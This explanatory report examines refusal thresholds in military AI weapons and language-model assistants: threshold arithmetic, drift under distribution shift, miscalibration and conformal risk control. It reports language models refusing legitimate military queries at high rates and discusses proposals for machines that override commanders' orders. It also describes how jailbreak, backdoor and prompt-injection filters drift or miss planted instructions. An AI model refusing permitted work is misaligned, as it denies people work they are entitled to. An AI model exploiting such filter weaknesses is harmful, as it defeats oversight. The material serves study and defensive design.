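# Refusal thresholds under distribution shift and adversarial deception in combat

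## What a refusal threshold is and how it can fail

Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence for weapons and staff work, and some of these systems can refuse instructions. Such a system computes a score for each order or target and does not comply if the score reaches a set value, called the refusal threshold. Engineers choose that value using test cases whose right answers they already know. Combat presents different cases, some of them arranged by an enemy, so anyone who relies on the system needs to know how much of its tested performance carries over. There is little public evidence from refusal systems in military service, and most of what researchers know comes from civilian AI models and mathematics.

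### Two machines that refuse

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay for the Center for War Studies, Holland Michel uses the term "agentic refusal" for cases where a computer system rejects or departs from an instruction in order to stay consistent with a higher goal. This doesn't require a conscience, and chatbots already do it when they refuse to explain how to make mustard gas. His military example is a weapon that is ordered to destroy a target but does not strike because the target is close to a large number of civilians.

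An operator of such a weapon might designate a vehicle as the target. Cameras and other sensors would detect the people around it, software would estimate how many civilians are within reach of the blast, and a last step would turn the estimate into a single number. If the number is too high, the weapon does not fire. An order that was lawful when the operator gave it may become unlawful a minute later if a bus pulls up.

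The other case is a language model on a staff officer's computer. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes one such product, WarClaw, which searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts briefings. Suppose the officer asks such an assistant what the law requires before a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on almost exactly that question, as one of 519 multiple-choice items based on American military doctrine. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, and only with feasible precautions. If the model refuses to answer, an officer who is trying to obey the law doesn't learn from it what the law requires.

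A weapon's designers can specify its refusal threshold as a number, but a language model usually has no such setting. Its training and standing instructions affect how readily it refuses, and researchers estimate its threshold from how often it refuses known kinds of requests.

### Whether machines should refuse at all

The legal case for refusal starts from every combatant's duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard (2021) explain that this duty covers only orders that a person of ordinary understanding would recognise as criminal. Soldiers must obey in less obvious cases, and even in obvious ones a court martial, loyalty to the unit or the fear of looking like a coward may deter them from refusing. Because a machine is not subject to these pressures, Grimal and Pollard want a future military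 AI to examine orders more widely than a soldier has to, much as a military lawyer would.

They propose a sequence of checks. The system first authenticates the order. It then tests whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. After that it compares the order with other treaties and national rules, and looks for motives such as revenge. If an order fails a check, the system can tell the order-giver what it found and allow a similar order to follow, reject the order while leaving similar ones possible, or reject it and block similar ones. Each check ends in yes or no, although the evidence behind it (how many people are in the building, how valuable the target is) is a matter of degree. The scheme does not set the threshold for a yes, so somebody has to choose it.

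Grimal and Pollard liken their machine to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error. They also note that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet. A machine that refuses orders could likewise cause harm if it overrides people because of a faulty reading.

Holland Michel's objection would apply even if the machine never misread anything. He argues that preventing a person from breaking the law is different from enabling that person to comply with it. When the machine blocks a commander's unlawful order, the commander has neither followed the law nor broken it but done "some third thing". The more closely designers tie refusal to legal rules, the less able the user is to follow those rules deliberately. Holland Michel grants that the practical results might look the same as those of human compliance. His objection is about who complies,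 so a better threshold cannot answer it, though handing doubtful cases back to a human might answer part of it.

EdgeRunner AI, the company behind WarClaw, approaches the problem from the other direction and wants its models to refuse no legitimate military query. Military action is inherently violent, and troops have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. Yet *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found refusal rates as high as 98.2% on queries that veterans wrote to be realistic and likely to provoke refusal. The company sells an alternative to the models it criticises. FitzGerald and colleagues would remove only the behaviours that stop troops from carrying out a mission and would keep many other safeguards. Their argument is about questions put to language models and doesn't cover a weapon that holds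 fire near a crowd.

The Pentagon may share this preference. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, obtained by Biddle, that called for "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies having agreed to it. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours.

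A machine that never refuses has the lowest possible refusal rate, but it also carries out every unlawful order it receives. Aiming to refuse no legitimate orders makes sense on a test set from which people have already removed all other orders. In the field, orders are not labeled as lawful or unlawful, so the machine has to tell them apart before it can treat them differently.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

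A system computes a *refusal score* for an order or target, with higher scores meaning that it is more likely to be unlawful. The system refuses if the score is at or above the *refusal threshold*. It can fail by refusing a lawful order, which is a *false refusal*, or by carrying out an order it should have refused, which is a *missed refusal*. The false refusal rate is the share of lawful orders that the system refuses, and the missed refusal rate is the share of unlawful orders that it carries out.

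Military tests so far have looked mostly at false refusals. Johns and colleagues define a false refusal rate as the percentage of doctrinally valid prompts that a model declines because of its safety filter. Outright refusals were rare in their results but tended to occur on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may engage or how they must treat detainees. FitzGerald and colleagues also test with queries they regard as legitimate, though they separate refusal from deflection, where the model gives a vague reply or changes the subject, and from cases where it lacks the information. A test made only of legitimate questions cannot reveal missed refusals, because it contains nothing that a model ought to refuse.

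Besides complying and refusing, a system may have a third option, *referral*, which passes the case to a human. Under Australian doctrine, soldiers should similarly seek clarification of ambiguous orders, and Grimal and Pollard think that refusing and asking for clarification would often be a machine's most likely first step. Referral needs two cut-offs, one above which the machine refers the case and a higher one above which it refuses by itself.

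A system has *calibrated confidence* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, nine in ten of the orders it rates 90% likely to be unlawful are unlawful. A refusal score need not be a probability. It can rank orders well from least to most suspicious without indicating how often orders with a given score are unlawful.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, scores for lawful orders follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Scores for unlawful orders follow N(2,1), the same curve centered at 2. The curves overlap, so some lawful orders score higher than some unlawful ones.

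If the designers will accept 5% missed refusals, the threshold is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. To catch 95% of unlawful orders, the machine must therefore also refuse the 36.1% of lawful orders that score 0.355 or more.

The rarity of unlawful orders makes the problem worse. Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful. Out of 100,000 orders, the machine refuses 95 of the 100 unlawful ones and about 36,100 of the 99,900 lawful ones, so only about 1 refusal in 380 is correct. A commander who sees a refusal has very little reason to believe it is correct, even though the machine is working exactly as designed.

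Moving the threshold changes the mix of errors:

| Refusal threshold | Missed refusals | False refusals | Correct refusals, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.355 | 5.0% | 36.1% | 1 in 380 |
| 1.000 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1 in 190 |
| 1.645 | 36.1% | 5.0% | 1 in 79 |
| 2.000 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 1 in 46 |

Calibrated confidence is the probability that an order is unlawful, given its score. At any score *s*, the unlawful curve is e^(2*s* − 2) times as high as the lawful one, and multiplying that ratio by the starting odds of 1 to 999 gives the odds that the order is unlawful. An order that scores 2, the average for unlawful orders, has only a 0.7% probability of being unlawful, but a machine with a threshold of 0.355 would refuse it. The probability does not reach one half until the score is about 4.45, so a machine that refused only orders more likely to be unlawful than lawful would carry out 99.3% of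 the unlawful ones.

At 0.355 the probability is about 1 in 3,600. Refusing at that level is worthwhile only to someone who considers one missed refusal at least 3,600 times as bad as one false refusal. Many people would accept that ratio if the missed refusal led to a massacre and the false refusal delayed a supply run. They might not accept it if the false refusal denied covering fire to a unit under attack. Anyone who sets a threshold chooses a ratio, knowingly or not, and arithmetic cannot determine which ratio is right.

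### Why moving the threshold cannot fix both errors

Raising the threshold lets more orders of every kind through, so missed refusals rise and false refusals fall. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the score distributions for lawful and unlawful orders have to move further apart. If unlawful orders scored N(3,1) instead of N(2,1), a threshold that missed 5% of them would falsely refuse 8.8% of lawful orders instead of 36.1%. At N(4,1), it would falsely refuse 0.9%, and about 1 refusal in 11 would be correct.

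Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, has a measure for each of these: sensitivity and criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) defines sensitivity, written *d′*, as the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread, and the criterion, written *c*, as the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. In the worked example, *d′* is 2 and the midpoint is 1. The threshold is 0.355, so *c* is 0.355 − 1 = −0.645. A negative *c* means the machine leans towards refusing.

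Civilian language models behave much as the theory predicts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's words. All 13 were readier to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. More explicit prompts had a similar effect, lowering the average criterion from 0.506 to 0.363 while *d′* hardly changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. Telling a model firmly to refuse bad requests mostly shifted its threshold and did little to help it recognise them. The estimates assume bell curves of equal width, and three of the models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the exact values. Still, an average *d′*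 near 2.4 suggests that the separation of 2 in the worked example is not an absurd guess, at least for language models.

New model generations can change either quantity. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks where they should act and tasks where they should hold back. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, *d′* barely changed (1.27 and 1.32), while the criterion moved clearly towards acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separated the tasks better than GPT-5.4 (*d′* rose from 1.37 to 1.78) and was also more inclined to act. A buyer who looked only at how often each new model held back could not distinguish these two changes.

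The curves are often close together because the score responds to the wrong thing. Johns and colleagues examined individual refusals and found that two models declined questions about weapons control status, apparently because terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered filters against violence. Lawful military orders are full of such terms. Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that rises with military vocabulary instead of unlawfulness. Fixing it requires better training or better information about the target.

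### Two ways the setting can fail

The 5% and the 36.1% come from the two curves, which engineers estimate from a *calibration set*, labelled cases that they keep out of training and use to choose the threshold. The threshold stays at 0.355 after the system ships, but the curves may shift.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between field cases and the calibration set, and it can arise without anyone intending it. A weapon whose designers chose its threshold on clear desert footage may be used in a smoke-filled city, and a language model tested on peacetime planning questions may receive clipped messages from a unit in contact. The shift can raise either error rate or both, and it may trigger no warning, because the system still computes scores and compares them with the same threshold.

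An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. One who knows that a weapon holds fire near civilians has a reason to make fighters look like civilians, and one who wants the other side blamed for an atrocity has a reason to make civilians look like fighters. Smoke raises some scores and lowers others haphazardly, but an enemy can try one disguise after another and keep whichever pushes the score across the threshold.

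## How error rates drift when field conditions differ from the test

Field cases can differ from the calibration set in three ways, even if nobody is trying to fool the machine. In covariate shift, the inputs look different, as when engineers tested a camera in daylight and troops use it at night. In label shift, unlawful orders become more or less common. In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes, for example because commanders have issued new rules of engagement or a school now houses an ammunition store. These shifts affect the two error rates differently, and label shift without the other two affects neither.

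### When the inputs look different

In the worked example, lawful orders score 0 on average and unlawful ones 2, and the threshold is 0.355. Suppose the system is then used in a smoke-filled city, where its sensors pick up less of what distinguishes the two kinds of order. The averages move closer together, to 0.5 for lawful orders and 1.2 for unlawful ones. The threshold is now 0.845 below the unlawful average instead of 1.645, so missed refusals rise from 5% to 19.9%. It is also below the lawful average instead of above it, so false refusals rise from 36.1% to 55.8%. If 1 order in 1,000 is still unlawful, about 1 refusal in 700 is correct, compared with 1 in 380 before.

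Moving the threshold cannot undo this, because the separation *d′* has fallen from 2 to 0.7. To bring missed refusals back to 5%, engineers would have to lower the threshold to −0.445, and the system would then refuse 82.8% of lawful orders.

Some changes in appearance shift both curves equally, without changing the distance between them. A new sensor that added half a point to every score would cut missed refusals to 1.6% but raise false refusals to 55.8%. One that subtracted half a point would cut false refusals to 19.6%, which users would probably welcome, but raise missed refusals to 12.6%. Engineers who noticed either change could correct it by moving the threshold half a point in the same direction.

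*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar case in civilian AI. It studies a detector of backdoors, hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave. The detector looks for an unusually low rate of agreement between models. On harmless prompts, the average rate ranged from about 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for school mathematics problems. Prompts with a trigger averaged far below this range, so low agreement remained a useful signal when the subject changed. But a threshold that suits mathematics problems could flag many harmless summaries.

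Error rates can also drift when nothing in the field has changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a safety filter that reads a language model's internal signals. When developers update the model, the false-alarm rate drifts from the 5% they had set the threshold to produce, although the filter still ranks cases in much the same order.

### When unlawful orders become more common

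Suppose lawful and unlawful orders each look as they did in testing, but the unlawful share rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, perhaps because discipline has broken down in a unit. The system still obeys 5% of unlawful orders and refuses 36.1% of lawful ones, because each error rate is measured within one kind of order. Out of 100,000 orders, it now refuses 4,750 of the 5,000 unlawful ones and about 34,300 of the 95,000 lawful ones. The share of refusals that are correct rises from 0.3% to 12%. A commander who had learned to ignore refusals when 1 in 380 was correct would now be ignoring correct refusals about one time in eight.

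The harm also rises, even though the error rates don't. For every 100,000 orders, the system used to carry out 5 unlawful ones and now carries out 250. The overall refusal rate rises only from 36.2% to 39.1%, so someone monitoring that rate alone would see little change.

The system's reported probabilities are no longer calibrated after this shift. An order that scores 2 had a 0.7% probability of being unlawful when unlawful orders were rare, but has a 28% probability when 1 order in 20 is unlawful. A system that still reports 0.7% understates the risk by a factor of 40. The best threshold also changes. For someone who considers a missed refusal 3,600 times as bad as a false one, it falls from 0.355 to about −1.63. The system would then refuse 95% of lawful orders, and it would be simpler to send every order to a human.

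This assumes the additional unlawful orders resemble the old ones. If most are of a type the system recognises poorly, the missed refusal rate will rise along with their number.

### When the same input deserves a different answer

Under concept shift, the right answers change but the scores do not, so the system refuses exactly the orders it would have refused before. Suppose new rules of engagement ban a type of strike that used to be lawful, and that 100 orders in every 100,000 fall under the ban. Their scores still follow the curve for lawful orders, so the system carries out about 64 of them. It was already missing 5 unlawful orders, so it now misses about 69 out of 200, or 34.4%. False refusals stay at 36.1%. The share of refusals that are correct rises slightly, to about 1 in 280, because some of the orders the system was wrongly refusing are now unlawful.

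Rules can also loosen. If enemy troops occupied buildings that had been off limits, half of the 100 unlawful orders might become lawful. Adding 50 orders to nearly 100,000 would hardly change the average false refusal rate, but the machine would refuse 95% of those 50, and they might be the most important orders that day.

Better training cannot correct errors caused by information missing from a system's inputs. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, built 64 pairs of cases for an AI email assistant. The request, the retrieved record and the proposed reply were identical within each pair, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. Any fixed rule based only on the text gives the same answer to both cases in a pair, so it gets 64 of the 128 right. A rule that also used the policy got all 128 right. Similarly, a weapon that computes its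 refusal score from camera images alone cannot account for a change in the rules of engagement unless its designers make the current rules one of its inputs.

The table compares the three shifts at the fixed threshold of 0.355.

| Change in the field | Missed refusals | False refusals | Correct refusals, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 36.1% | 1 in 380 |
| Smoke brings the two averages closer | 19.9% | 55.8% | 1 in 700 |
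| Unlawful orders rise to 1 in 20 | 5.0% | 36.1% | 1 in 8 |
| New rules make 100 more orders per 100,000 unlawful | 34.4% | 36.1% | 1 in 280 |

The shifts often occur together. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that new surroundings can change both how radar echoes look and the right answer for a given echo. A unit that moves from open country into an occupied town will probably face all three shifts in the same week.

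### Target recognition outside its test conditions

Armed forces have published little about how refusal systems perform when conditions change. The closest evidence concerns target recognition, which matters because a weapon that misidentifies its target cannot assess whether the strike is lawful.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes the best-known military example, an Air Force test from 2021. Testers first gave an experimental program angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile, then switched it to a second sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time on the new data, while its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the choice of training data. A weapon that held fire only when the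 program's confidence was low would have held fire on few of those mistakes.

The figures come from an official's spoken summary, which gave no sample size. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test doesn't show which change caused the drop in performance. The program is also several years old. Radar researchers have since published larger and better-documented tests that show the same kind of steep drop.

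Synthetic aperture radar makes images of the ground from radar echoes, in any weather and at any hour. Researchers test recognition programs under *standard operating conditions*, where the training and test images come from similar circumstances, and under *extended operating conditions*, where something differs, such as the angle or the surroundings. On MSTAR, a 1990s American collection of radar images of military vehicles, modern programs reach about 99% accuracy under standard conditions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, explain why that accuracy doesn't carry over to extended conditions. Even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Images of the same vehicle then differ more and images of different vehicles differ less, so the curves in the worked example get wider and move closer together.

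*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a newer collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types, taken from a drone. The two best programs identified 96.0% and 96.4% of vehicles under standard conditions. When trained on images from open ground and tested on images from a city, a factory and woodland, they identified 16.5% and 19.5%. When the training images all came from a shallow angle of 15° and the test images from steeper angles, they identified 43.1% and 39.9%. Guessing would give 2.5%. Both programs still identified 88% or 89% of vehicles when the radar frequency changed, so the drop in accuracy depends heavily on which condition changes.

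Part of the reason is that the programs were recognising the scenery. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicles in the same collection and trained a network on what was left. Under standard conditions, it still identified the right vehicle in 63.3% of images. A network given whole images was right 96.8% of the time on the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on new ones. Blanking out the background raised accuracy on new scenes to 30.8%.

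Shaya also measured the effect of angle with the amount of training data held constant. Accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Training on more angles did not help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

The most worrying result for refusal comes from an experiment with incomplete image libraries. Shaya gave a network images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of another 10 types at only one. When tested on those 10 types at the other angle, 45° away, the network named them correctly 9.0% of the time and mistook them for one of the 30 types 89.5% of the time. When it had no images of any vehicle at the test angle, it named the 10 types correctly 22.4% of the time. The network had apparently learned that any vehicle seen from that angle must be one of the 30 types it had already seen from there.

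An army is likely to have many images of enemy tanks and few of local ambulances. If its library showed tanks from every angle and ambulances from only one, the same effect could cause the system to classify ambulances as tanks, and each such mistake would lower the refusal score when it should rise. Shaya points out that the viewing angle is always available to the system, so it could refer a case to an analyst whenever the library has a large gap at that angle. These tests did not include an enemy, who could make classification harder still with painted trucks and decoys.

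### Safety filters on new text

Filters for language models have the same problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured it directly for detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 examples from a curated collection. With its threshold fixed, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four language models it was protecting. The rates were higher because the real users wrote differently from the people who had produced the curated examples.

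Xiao's main experiment tested DonkeyRail, a public filter for AI agents that answer email. The filter compares an agent's reply with the messages it has retrieved and raises an alert if they overlap too much, since the overlap may mean that a malicious instruction is copying itself from one message to the next. For each of two models, Xiao used 192 legitimate replies to choose a threshold that raised no alerts on them. On 192 new legitimate replies, the filter raised 15 false alerts for GPT-6 Luna and 69 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

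Chance is a poor explanation for the 69 alerts. If the replies were independent, a filter that raised no alerts in 192 cases would very probably have an underlying alert rate below 2%. The replies came in groups that shared a template, which weakens that calculation, but not enough to explain so many alerts. In an earlier run, the calibrated threshold raised no false alerts on new replies from the same templates as the calibration replies. The later run changed both the templates and the format of the stored emails, so either change could be responsible.

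Half of the legitimate tasks asked the agent to quote a message or reuse a template, so the better an agent followed its instructions, the more its replies overlapped with the source. Sol completed nearly all of these tasks and Luna fewer than half, which probably explains why Sol set off more alerts. Of the 19 Luna replies that passed on a planted instruction, the filter caught 11 at its default threshold but only one at the higher, calibrated threshold.

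### How the choice of questions changes a refusal rate

Buyers have to infer a language model's refusal threshold from the share of test questions it refuses, and that share depends heavily on the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI gave the same models three sets of military questions. Army veterans wrote the first set of 221 without help from AI. Three AI models rewrote the veterans' questions into 1,500 variations for the second set. One AI model wrote the third set of 1,047 from a list of 62 topics, such as drone swarms. Johns and colleagues tested some of the same models on their own set of 519 multiple-choice questions about military doctrine. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused.

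| Model | Veterans' questions | AI variations on them | AI questions from a topic list | Multiple-choice doctrine questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 80.8 | 30.1 | 27.6 | not tested |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 41.6 | 27.4 | 84.3 | not tested |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 83.3 | 57.0 | 75.2 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8 | 8.9 | 24.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7 | 73.4 | 84.8 | 0 |

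An army that tested Command R+ on the questions from the topic list would expect it to refuse about a quarter of the time, but it would refuse four out of five of the veterans' questions. The same army would wrongly reject Grok 4.1 Fast (without reasoning), which refuses far less often on realistic questions than on the topic list. GPT-5 Mini refused almost everything the veterans asked and none of the doctrine questions.

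Much of the gap comes from how the researchers selected questions. FitzGerald and colleagues wanted questions that a model was likely to refuse, so their figures do not describe routine headquarters work. Johns and colleagues instead reviewed their questions to keep violent content out, so that a refusal would not simply be a reaction to alarming words. The highest refusal rate they found for any model was 1.7%, or 9 of 519 questions.

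Question format probably matters as well. Multiple-choice questions require only a letter, while the veterans' questions require a written answer. A model that refuses to explain how to breach a building may still answer a multiple-choice question about when troops may enter one. The studies also count refusals differently. Johns and colleagues treat any reply other than one of the listed letters as a refusal. FitzGerald and colleagues count blank replies separately. In their study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave blank replies to 12.8% of the veterans' questions and refused another 33.5%.

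FitzGerald and colleagues describe the questions from the topic list as fairly simplistic and often unrealistic, and some have no answer, such as one about the weaknesses of "the carrier" that doesn't say which carrier. These faults may explain why the results for that set match those for the veterans' set only loosely, but they don't explain why Command R+ and Grok moved in opposite directions. The AI variations are a better substitute for comparing models, because models that refused more of the veterans' questions also tended to refuse more of the variations, with a correlation above 0.9. But every model refused fewer of the variations, often by a wide margin, so the set is misleading about how often any one model will refuse a soldier.

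EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in these results, but its measurements are more credible because it also published a 96.7% refusal rate for one of its own models on the veterans' questions. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual figures may not apply to newer models. The results are more likely to keep depending on the choice of questions, since that effect comes from the tests as much as from the models.

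### Why rescaling confidence does not help

Distribution shift would be less dangerous if a system's confidence fell along with its accuracy, because the system could then refer doubtful cases to a human. For this purpose, engineers build *selective classifiers*, programs that answer only when their confidence reaches a set level. A perfect one would be more confident in every case it gets right than in any case it gets wrong.

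*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares classifiers that can abstain with an ideal one that abstains first on the cases it would get wrong. Rabanser and Papernot tested them on simulated points that had been stretched, rotated and moved; photographs with increasing artificial damage; and tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The larger the shift, the further the classifiers fell below the ideal. They made many of their errors with high confidence, so abstaining when confidence was low no longer left them with the easy cases.

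None of those images were military, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing with satellite and aerial images, which are closer to the images a targeting system processes. It tested 16 image-recognition models and added simulated cloud and other disturbances to the images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, and a rule that set aside low-confidence images still accepted nearly all the images. Models trained on overhead imagery became more overconfident than models trained on ordinary photographs. On two of the datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 2 percentage points in clear conditions to 44 under severe cloud for the overhead-imagery models, and from about 2 to 25 for the others.

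The usual remedy for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*. It divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant *T* before a formula converts them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a *T* below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 100%. Engineers choose the *T* that makes stated confidence match accuracy most closely on a set of labelled cases.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number, so when there are only two possible answers, lawful and unlawful, it doesn't change which orders look more suspicious than others. If the engineers adjust the threshold to match, the machine refuses exactly the same orders as before. If they keep the threshold at the same stated probability, they effectively move it, exchanging one kind of error for the other. With more than two answers, temperature scaling can change the ranking slightly, but Rabanser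 and Papernot found that on a standard set of photographs it improved calibration and left the shortfall from perfect ranking almost unchanged.

Old data doesn't contain the right value of *T* either. In the worked example, the factor e^(2*s* − 2), which converts the starting odds into the odds for an order with score *s*, is exactly right for the calibration set, so the best *T* for that set is 1 and temperature scaling changes nothing. After smoke moves the averages to 0.5 and 1.2, the correct factor is e^(0.7*s* − 0.595). The difference is largest for orders that look safe. An order that scores −1 has a stated probability of about 1 in 55,000 of being unlawful, but the true probability is about 1 in 3,600. The machine carries out such orders, although they are 15 times as likely to be unlawful as the stated probability implies.

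Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), researchers fitted temperature scaling on one large collection of chest X-rays and applied it to another. Calibration did not improve consistently, and confidence in wrong diagnoses rose because the *T* fitted to the first collection was below 1, which increases confidence. Lehmann and colleagues found that neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models could make up for the damage done by cloud. A more elaborate statistical method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it in clear weather.

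Fresh labelled cases from the field would help in some situations. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests programs that estimate whether a safety filter has made the right decision. On unfamiliar data, even the best-calibrated program was off by about 20 percentage points on average, but the programs' estimates ranked right decisions above wrong ones fairly well. New labels could correct the percentages in such cases, and statistical corrections for shift can sometimes do so with less. In the smoke-filled city, new labels would calibrate the machine's probabilities, but it would still have to refuse 82.8% of lawful orders to catch 95% of unlawful ones. The labels may also come late, since investigators can take months to establish whether a strike was lawful.

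## Conformal risk control: setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The threshold of 0.355 in the worked example was easy to find because the example gives the exact curve for unlawful orders. In practice, engineers have a limited number of labelled cases and no curve. If they choose the threshold that misses exactly 5% of those cases, the true miss rate will be slightly above 5% on average, because they fitted the threshold to those same cases. Conformal risk control corrects for this. It works with any refusal score, even a bad one, and doesn't require the scores to follow bell curves. However, it assumes that field cases are exchangeable with the calibration set, so it doesn't prevent the drift described above.

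### Exchangeability

Cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Formally, random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

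Suppose military lawyers have 200 unlawful orders on file. Engineers shuffle them, use 199 for calibration and keep one back as a test. The shuffle makes the 200 cases exchangeable. The next unlawful order that a unit receives in combat was not part of the shuffle, so the engineers have to assume that it is exchangeable with the filed ones. The assumption is false if the files come from a different kind of war, or if the rules have changed since.

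If this assumption holds and no two scores are equal, the new order's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 200, so it has a 10 in 200 chance of being among the ten lowest. The guarantee depends on every rank being equally likely.

### The algorithm

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for any system with an adjustable setting λ, where a higher λ means more caution. For a refusal system, λ can be the refusal threshold with its sign reversed, so raising λ lowers the threshold and makes the system refuse more. The engineers then take four steps.

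1. They fix the scoring program and compute a refusal score for each of *n* labelled cases. To control missed refusals, they use only orders that the system should refuse.
2. At each setting λ, they give every case a loss, which is 1 if the system would carry out the order and 0 if it would not. The average of these losses is R(λ), the missed refusal rate on the calibration set.
3. They add a correction for the limited number of cases. It depends on B, the largest loss that one case can have, which here is 1.
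4. They choose the smallest λ, and so the highest refusal threshold, that satisfies

(n/(n+1))·R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

where α is the target error rate. If no setting satisfies the rule, the system must refuse everything.

The correction counts the next order as one more calibration case that the system missed. With *k* misses among *n* cases, the rule becomes (k+1)/(n+1) ≤ α. At a 5% target, 199 cases allow 9 misses, because 10/200 is exactly 5%. The threshold is then the tenth lowest score, and the system would carry out only the nine orders that score below it.

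*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the same count to a language model that either submits an answer or abstains. With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, the threshold may let through at most 18 wrong answers, so the expected rate of wrong submissions is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

Losses can also be graded. Designers might count the civilians whom a missed refusal endangers, up to a cap of 100, so that B is 100. To keep the average at or below 0.5 per unlawful order, they would need at least 199 cases even if the system endangered no civilians in any of them, and a higher cap would require more cases.

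The method also requires that the loss never rise as the system becomes more cautious, and that the most cautious setting always meet the target. A loss that counts missed refusals satisfies both conditions, since a system that refuses everything carries out no unlawful orders.

### Why the guarantee holds

With 199 calibration cases and 9 allowed misses, the system carries out a new unlawful order only if the order's score is below the tenth lowest calibration score. The new score must then be among the ten lowest of all 200, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%, under exchangeability. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the curve or the quality of the score.

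Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general case by comparing the actual rule's setting with a hypothetical one, the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n+1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. The actual rule counts the new case at its maximum possible loss, so its setting is always at least as cautious as the hypothetical one. More caution never raises the loss, so the new case's loss at the actual setting is no greater than at the hypothetical one. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1 cases, so its expected loss at the hypothetical setting equals the average loss over all of them, which is at most α.

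The rule is only slightly stricter than it needs to be. If the scores are independent draws without ties, the expected missed refusal rate is between α − 1/(n+1) and α. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of each intestinal growth that an image program fails to mark. They calibrated on 1,000 images and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

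A guaranteed error rate does not make a system useful. The system in the worked example would refuse about 36% of lawful orders, and a system with a worse score would refuse more of them under the same guarantee.

### How many unlawful orders the method needs

With 19 cases, a 5% target allows no misses, since (0+1)/20 is exactly 5%. With 18 cases, even zero misses gives 1/19, or 5.3%, so the system must refuse everything. At a target of 0.1%, engineers need at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 the system must catch them all.

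Even with those 999 cases, such a target would be impractical in the worked example. A threshold with a true miss rate of 0.1% on unlawful orders would be about −1.09, and at that threshold the system would refuse 86% of lawful orders.

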